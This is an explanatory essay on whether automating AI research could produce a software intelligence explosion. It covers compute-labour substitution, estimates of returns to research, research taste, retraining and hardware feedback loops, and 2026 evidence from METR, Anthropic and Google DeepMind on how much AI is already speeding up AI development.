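Greenblatt's rule assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, that allows for the possibility that it can't:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the pace of research, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is the combined labour of people and AIs. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is one, the formula becomes a product like Greenblatt's.

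Take an elasticity of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and give compute and labour equal weights. Start with one unit of each, so that *Y* is also 1. If automation multiplies labour by a thousand while compute stays the same, then:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/1,000) = 1.998

A thousandfold rise in labour yields slightly less than a doubling of output. With these values the formula is identical to Amdahl's law for a process in which half of the work becomes a thousand times as fast. At other elasticities the results are very different:

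| Elasticity between compute and labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.67 | 3.8x | 4x |
| 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| 0.91 | 18x | about 1,000x |
| 1 | 32x | no limit |
| 2 | 266x | no limit |

One study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. The research group Epoch AI has used this figure to argue that limited compute would soon halt any acceleration from software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, calculates that an elasticity of about 0.7 would cap the rate of AI software improvement at about six times today's.

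Davidson doubts that factory data are a good guide to automated research. Factory studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, and automated research might change it by a factor of thousands. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers may also become smarter and think faster. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AIs might find such methods in weeks. Davidson also finds the low limits on the speed-up hard to believe. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, an unlimited supply of researchers far cleverer than any person could at most double the pace of progress.

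He guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. If so, compute would have little effect on the early stages of an acceleration but might matter a great deal later. But he bases this guess mainly on his sense of what abundant researchers could achieve, which is the point in dispute.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to give up some experiments to run more automated researchers, so it could be difficult to multiply labour by a thousand without reducing the compute available for experiments.

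### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over the period while wages rose. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests that compute can readily replace labour.

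The first model treats labour and raw compute as the inputs to research and estimates an elasticity of substitution between them of 2.58. They would then be strong substitutes, and compute would not be an obstacle. The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

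A simplified example with invented figures shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its earlier level, and a company buys 20 times as much research compute per employee. Its spending on compute per employee has risen fivefold despite the lower price, which implies an elasticity of about 2.2. Now suppose that its largest training runs have grown a hundredfold over the same period. A near-frontier experiment then costs 25 times as much as before, and the company can run only a fifth as many per employee. If compute is measured in these experiments, the elasticity is 0.5, because the company is spending five times as much per employee on something that has become far more expensive, as if it had no good alternative.

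The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed for this reason. Forethought offers a good argument against the second model. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible. Progress should have slowed down if it depended on those experiments, but it did not.

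The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate in particular badly wrong. Their first estimate is also uncertain, since it drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

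Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieves. Companies could do this more cheaply by varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

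### Research taste

Faster coding effectively gives a laboratory more labour, which adds less and less to output when compute is scarce. Better research taste works like extra compute because the laboratory learns more from each experiment. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour doubled output. If better taste also made every unit of compute ten times as informative, output would rise to about 20 times its original level.

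A researcher with good taste can drop a bad idea before it uses any compute, test a promising one on a smaller model, and stop a failing run early. Good programmers can also save compute by making experiments run more efficiently, but these savings may run out. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code already running at 50% efficiency can improve only twofold.

Estimates of how much better research taste could get are largely guesswork. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. In his comments on Newman's post, Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of compute as the best one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that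 gap might then get a hundred times as much out of compute as that employee. Greenblatt thinks this is reasonable because he sees no sign of the gains shrinking within the human range. But some of the difference between researchers may be luck, and some experiments may have results that no amount of taste could predict.

Taste may also be hard to train. An AI can practise coding millions of times because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but finding out whether a research idea was good may take weeks of compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making existing models cheaper to run, where results are easier to check, than with designing new architectures. In mid-2025 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments or setting research strategy, although Anthropic has since begun to compare its models' research decisions with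 those of its staff.

Small experiments take less compute, but their results can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in AI algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. A researcher who tested such an improvement on a small model might wrongly discard it. If this is common, a company might have to run many near-frontier experiments to teach an AI the research taste it would need to work without them.

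Taste might also be many skills instead of one. Lifland replied to Newman that taste seems to carry over fairly well between areas of research. If so, a single AI with excellent taste could improve the whole process. Newman suspects that areas as different as coding and legal analysis each need their own ways of generating data and judging results. If Newman is right, Amdahl's law applies to taste as well, and progress will be limited by the areas where AI's judgement is still poor.

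## When AI improvements speed up the next improvements

AIs that do research at an AI company help write the software their successors will run on. Automation might therefore keep making research faster, or it might speed research up only once.

Suppose a laboratory hands all its research to AI and the work goes five times as fast. If it stays at that pace, the speed-up is a one-off. It becomes self-sustaining only if each improvement arrives sooner than the last without the laboratory adding people or chips. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion when better software alone is enough to cause it on a fixed stock of hardware. Progress could also slow down after the initial jump if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AIs' ability to find them.

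### Returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest ideas have already been found. If it takes six, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

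The outcome depends on whether the research needed for each doubling of software efficiency grows faster than the AI workforce. Economists describe this with the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doing as much research again as everyone has done so far would make software four times as efficient.

The condition for an explosion follows in a few steps. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the cumulative research effort. By the definition of *r*, *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*. To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research it does per month is proportional to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient can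 run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore has twice the workforce of the one before, and:

time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, if the first takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2.0 times | 4, 8, 16 and 32 months |
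| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 times | 4, 4, 4 and 4 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | about 0.7 times | 4, 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. When *r* is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would take less than 14 months in total, and software would become infinitely efficient within that time. That can't happen, so at least one assumption must fail before then.

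The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, that extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, that they need no extra compute for experiments, and that a laboratory can use each improvement immediately without training a new model. It also treats *r* as constant and measures AI researchers by their number alone. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

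Even with *r* below 1, progress could be fast for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. They think this is roughly comparable to how fast the best AI systems improve today from software and hardware together. The AI in their example would also start out able to do all AI research.

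### What the data suggest

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from research that people have done. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The study behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* is the source of most of their figures. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and got a median estimate of 1.4 for *r*, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

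Eth and Davidson consider several other fields, none of them very close to frontier AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Why it may be a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | It measures the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The methods studied do not use deep learning, on which modern AI depends |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | It measures savings in data, not compute |
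| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | The methods typically do not use deep learning |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 | The methods typically do not use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Eth and Davidson had only rough data on research effort |

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They think *r* could be up to twice as high once they include improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools. It could plausibly be twice as high again because newer AI can do things that older AI could not do at all. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But researchers made the past gains while their compute was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson reduce the range to 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

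At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 30% less time. Under this estimate, progress could either speed up or slow down. Each adjustment is a guess of about a factor of two, and together they affect the estimate at least as much as the data do. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people do nothing to prevent it.

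Epoch AI is more cautious. It gives most weight to chess, where its data are best. Developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate how much stronger each improvement makes it. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. For image recognition, reinforcement learning, logic problems and linear programming, it had only one average rate of progress for each field. Its central estimates for all four are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

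These values are higher than those for most research. Epoch AI estimates about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, and an earlier study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues got 0.32. Even at 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. An explosion may therefore be more likely in software than in most other fields.

Epoch AI's biggest doubt is that these estimates may credit researchers with progress that came partly from better hardware. Software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better chips let researchers try more complex ideas. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with software improving explosively by itself, but are not strong evidence for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that the evidence is inconclusive but still recommends preparing for the possibility.

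Newer estimates are somewhat higher. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists reasons such figures could be too high or too low. For example, counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. The estimate of *r* will be wrong if the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributes ideas and is growing at a different rate.

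### How fast and how far

A forecast requires knowing not only *r* but also how fast progress is when the process begins and where it ends. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat all three as uncertain. They draw a value for each from a plausible range, calculate how progress would unfold, and repeat this many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Their central value for *r* is 1.2 and their range is 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6, about 40% less time.

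Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means what AI has recently gained in a year from better software and more compute together. Their typical explosion is therefore large but falls far short of the runaway process in the table when *r* is 2.

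The limit on how efficient software can become is probably the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would assign more probability to very large explosions.

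The pace also depends on something that *r* conceals. A more general model, which economists use for research of all kinds, has two separate parameters:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*E* is current research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. The returns to research are the ratio *r* = λ/β. If AI does all the research and *E* is proportional to *S*, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. This matches the simpler formula when λ is 1.

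*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

However, a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is no more than 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. This gives an *r* of 1.25, not much lower than the 1.39 in the other calculation. But each doubling of software efficiency would take 95% as long as the last, so from the same starting point it would take more than six years for progress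 to become ten times as fast. Software would by then be about three trillion times as efficient. So people who agree that *r* is a little above 1 could still disagree about whether an explosion would take months or most of a decade.

### A singularity from research taste alone

Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* mainly from trends in how much compute AI needs to reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is more useful to study. It expects better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, because faster coding adds little once compute is scarce.

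The project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where better taste is enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last, without more compute or better coding. Ideas get harder to find, so a given gain in capabilities takes increasing research effort, but the AIs' taste also improves, so each experiment contributes more. The doublings speed up if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

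Suppose taste doesn't quite improve fast enough to keep pace, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. An *r* of about 0.8 would give the same result in the simple formula. The sixth doubling would take about two and a half times as long as the first.

The forecasters ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In some, AI went from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months, usually through a taste-only singularity. In others, progress slowed before that point, and AI needed more compute to reach superintelligence.

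Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, considers it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion but trusts it less for takeoff speed than for timelines.

### What could stop the acceleration

Ideas get harder to find partly because each can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. They can't make those gains again. The estimates of *r* allow for this difficulty, but only as far as it appears in past data.

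In the same paper's model, an explosion also requires the share of tasks that only humans can do to shrink quickly enough. If that share shrinks more slowly than AI labour grows, its rate of decline determines whether progress accelerates. A laboratory's AI researchers could therefore multiply rapidly without producing an explosion if they were not learning the remaining tasks.

Fixed compute may be a more serious obstacle. Whitfill and Wu show how the conditions for an explosion depend on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as in the general model. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas were getting easier to find, a constant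 number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion without automation.

When the elasticity is exactly 1, labour still helps, but less than the usual estimates of *r* imply. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where compute accounts for about two-thirds of the input to research and labour for one-third. If only labour grows, the effective returns are about a third as large. An *r* of 1.5 would become 0.5, and each doubling would take twice as long as the last instead of about 20% less time. This correction alone would lower most published estimates of *r* from values that imply an explosion to values that imply a slowdown.

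Eth and Davidson give several replies. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also teach researchers about large models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much compute. And laboratories with plenty of AI labour but few chips could move to research that needs less compute, such as improving the tools a finished model uses.

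These replies are reasonable, but they don't fully address the possibility that growing compute gave researchers new ideas to find. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute and relatively small ones at low levels. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have no new scales to explore, and might run out of good ideas at their current scale sooner than past data suggest.

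Data could run short too. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. AI research may be similar, since an AI can test whether a change to the software works. Biology might depend more on slow, costly physical experiments.

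#### Retraining time

Training a leading AI system from scratch takes months. If each generation of AI has to finish training before it can help build the next, training time limits how often the process can repeat.

This delay would not necessarily prevent an explosion, because more efficient software can also make training faster. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a laboratory makes training 30 times as efficient. It uses part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective compute. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. The laboratory gives up some of the improvement in each generation to save time.

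Laboratories could also improve a finished model without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools or a short period of extra training. Davidson built a simple model of the retraining problem and concluded that retraining would make the period between fully automated research and superhuman AI one to three times as long. The extra time would matter to a government trying to respond, but progress that took two years instead of one would still be fast enough to count as an explosion.

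Ord gives more weight to the delay, which he calls the generation time. He shows that capabilities cannot grow without limit by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes two months, there can be only six in a year, and each improves on the last by only a finite amount. Since laboratories can't shorten training forever, he expects the fastest phase to end when they reach the shortest generation time they can manage.

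Ruling out a singularity does not rule out extraordinarily fast growth. Suppose a measure of AI capability squared at equal intervals, rising from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. It would overtake any exponential curve but never become infinite. Ord argues that the usual equations leave out this possibility because they allow faster-than-exponential growth only when it leads to a singularity.

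#### Limits to efficiency

There is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, however good the software is. As software gets close to that limit, *r* must fall towards zero. Acceleration stops once *r* drops below 1, which could happen long before software reaches the limit.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, very roughly estimates how much more efficient AI training could become. It assumes that training the first AI as capable as top human experts will take about 10^29 basic calculations. A person's brain does perhaps 10^24 while growing up and learning, which suggests that AI training could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching people. The authors guess that a further factor of ten million might be possible, for a total gain of about a trillion, or 12 factors of ten.

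The factor of ten million is mostly speculation, and the factor of 100,000 depends on how the first such AI comes about. If companies could train it with 10^27 calculations, they would already have achieved a hundredfold of the possible improvement. That would leave a factor of 10^10 instead of 10^12, which is still more than 30 doublings.

### Slower loops through chips and factories

AI can also improve AI by increasing the supply of compute. Forethought describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay and ceiling:

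| Loop | What AI would automate | Main delay | Possible growth in effective compute | Chance that it would accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, less for smaller changes | About a trillionfold | 50% |
| Chip technology | All research and design at companies that develop chips and chip-making equipment | Months to adapt chip plants, then many months to make the new chips | About a millionfold | 65% |
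| Chip production | All the work of making chips, from mining the materials to building and running the plants | Years to build new plants | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, a billion times more with all the Sun's energy | 80% |

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in this order. Chip design is mostly mental work, like software research, but it depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person and requires engineers to test their ideas on physical equipment.

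The slower loops look more likely to sustain themselves. Eth and Davidson cite a historical *r* of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the chips used in AI, although both figures may be too high. The figures are also based on all research spending, including equipment, so the returns to AI labour alone would be lower. The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots could build about twice as many machines, and any improvement in robot technology would push the returns above 1.

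Physics sets the ceilings. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with current methods, and about a million times better if their energy use approached the minimum that conventional computing requires. Chip production could grow until it used all the energy available for it.

The loops also reinforce each other, so software progress that would fade by itself could continue. In the simple model, research effort is proportional to software efficiency on a fixed stock of chips. If compute grows too, research effort is proportional to compute multiplied by software efficiency. For *r* below 1, software then settles into steady growth:

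growth rate of software = *r* / (1 − *r*) × growth rate of compute

With *r* at 0.5 and no new chips, each doubling of software would take twice as long as the last. If compute doubled every year, software would eventually double every year too. With *r* at 0.8 and the same growth in compute, software would eventually double four times a year. If AI also designed the chips and built the plants, its progress would make compute grow faster, so the whole system could accelerate even though software alone could not.

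Forethought therefore puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. It calls these figures very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process.

It describes two ways in which the slower loops could take over. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough to make progress accelerate. Once robots can build chip plants, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and gradually accelerates until effective compute doubles in a matter of months or less. In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain. Growth in the chip supply later starts a second acceleration, which is slow at first because new plants take years to build. Someone who saw software progress level off might think the explosion was over,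 even though the slower loops had barely begun.

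## How much of AI research AI does today

Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was already speeding up AI research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

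METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and results that can be graded. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

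### How METR arrived at a doubling

The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the estimate's uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Going from 90% to 95% on a test is a small improvement if the last questions are only a little harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. Under different assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x, which is almost no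 acceleration, to 2.9x, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. From the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR is a little more cautious, and says only that the unreleased models make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

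When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4x. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would not reliably indicate Anthropic's progress.

The faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably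 the biggest factor.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate gives about the same result. Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

METR's account mostly describes AI helping people with their research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" there.

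#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company did this because the confidential details could help its competitors go faster. Readers therefore can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or several intermediate measures that METR considered important. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

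The redactions also cover details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, and it is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, which is a reason to take them seriously. But it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it might not have settled the matter. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also admits that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

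### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace of progress means roughly tripling the pace of software progress, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

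Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra's formula has the same form as Greenblatt's, but gives labour and experiment compute an exponent of 0.5 each. If experiment compute keeps growing as before, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. The labour required depends heavily on the exponent. For a threefold speed-up, researchers would have to be about 5 times as productive if labour's exponent were two-thirds, about 7 times with the 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule of thumb, and 27 times if it were one-third.

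Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company can't hire people fast enough to make up for this, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She compares a 10x uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, she stresses, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

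Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report something similar. In October they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But these answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The agreement is therefore a weak check on Cotra's estimate, particularly because a slightly different exponent would have moved it a long way from 12.

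### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer, from which Kwa inferred an uplift of about 2.5x, almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

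In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The question asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. That restriction is sensible because AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Counting it as four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate its value, since nobody was going to spend that long on it.

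Anthropic also tests each new model on a small research engineering task. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

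Mythos Preview is clearly far better than people at this task. But a model can rewrite the code, time it and try again repeatedly, and few research questions give such quick and reliable feedback. The code a company uses for its largest training runs probably has much less waste left to remove.

#### The 129 wrong turns

Anthropic tried to measure judgement as well. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that sent the session off course. It then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

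Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic warns that the comparison with humans is not fair, because it deliberately chose moments when the human choice left room for improvement. A model that won every time might still be a worse researcher overall if it made mistakes at moments when the person did well. The test is more useful for comparing models, but with only 129 cases, chance alone could shift either percentage by about eight points in each direction. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. Claude was also the judge, and its judgments may be biased toward suggestions that resemble its own.

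### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more compute and to investment in the organisation.

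AI was nevertheless writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, though people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration if AI can write most of the code at two leading companies and only one of them doubles its pace of progress.

A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

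The two accounts could both be true. The most recent gains may have come too late to affect the October analysis. AI could also have contributed a lot while the pace held steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Still, a series of measurements deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, and the October finding is the best reason to doubt that every leading company is accelerating as Anthropic seems to be.

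### Testing whether AI can do research

Company-wide figures mix AI's contribution with everything else a company does. Several groups have instead given AI a piece of research and looked at what it produced.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and draws the conclusions. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so that a model can't do better merely because it is a better programmer.

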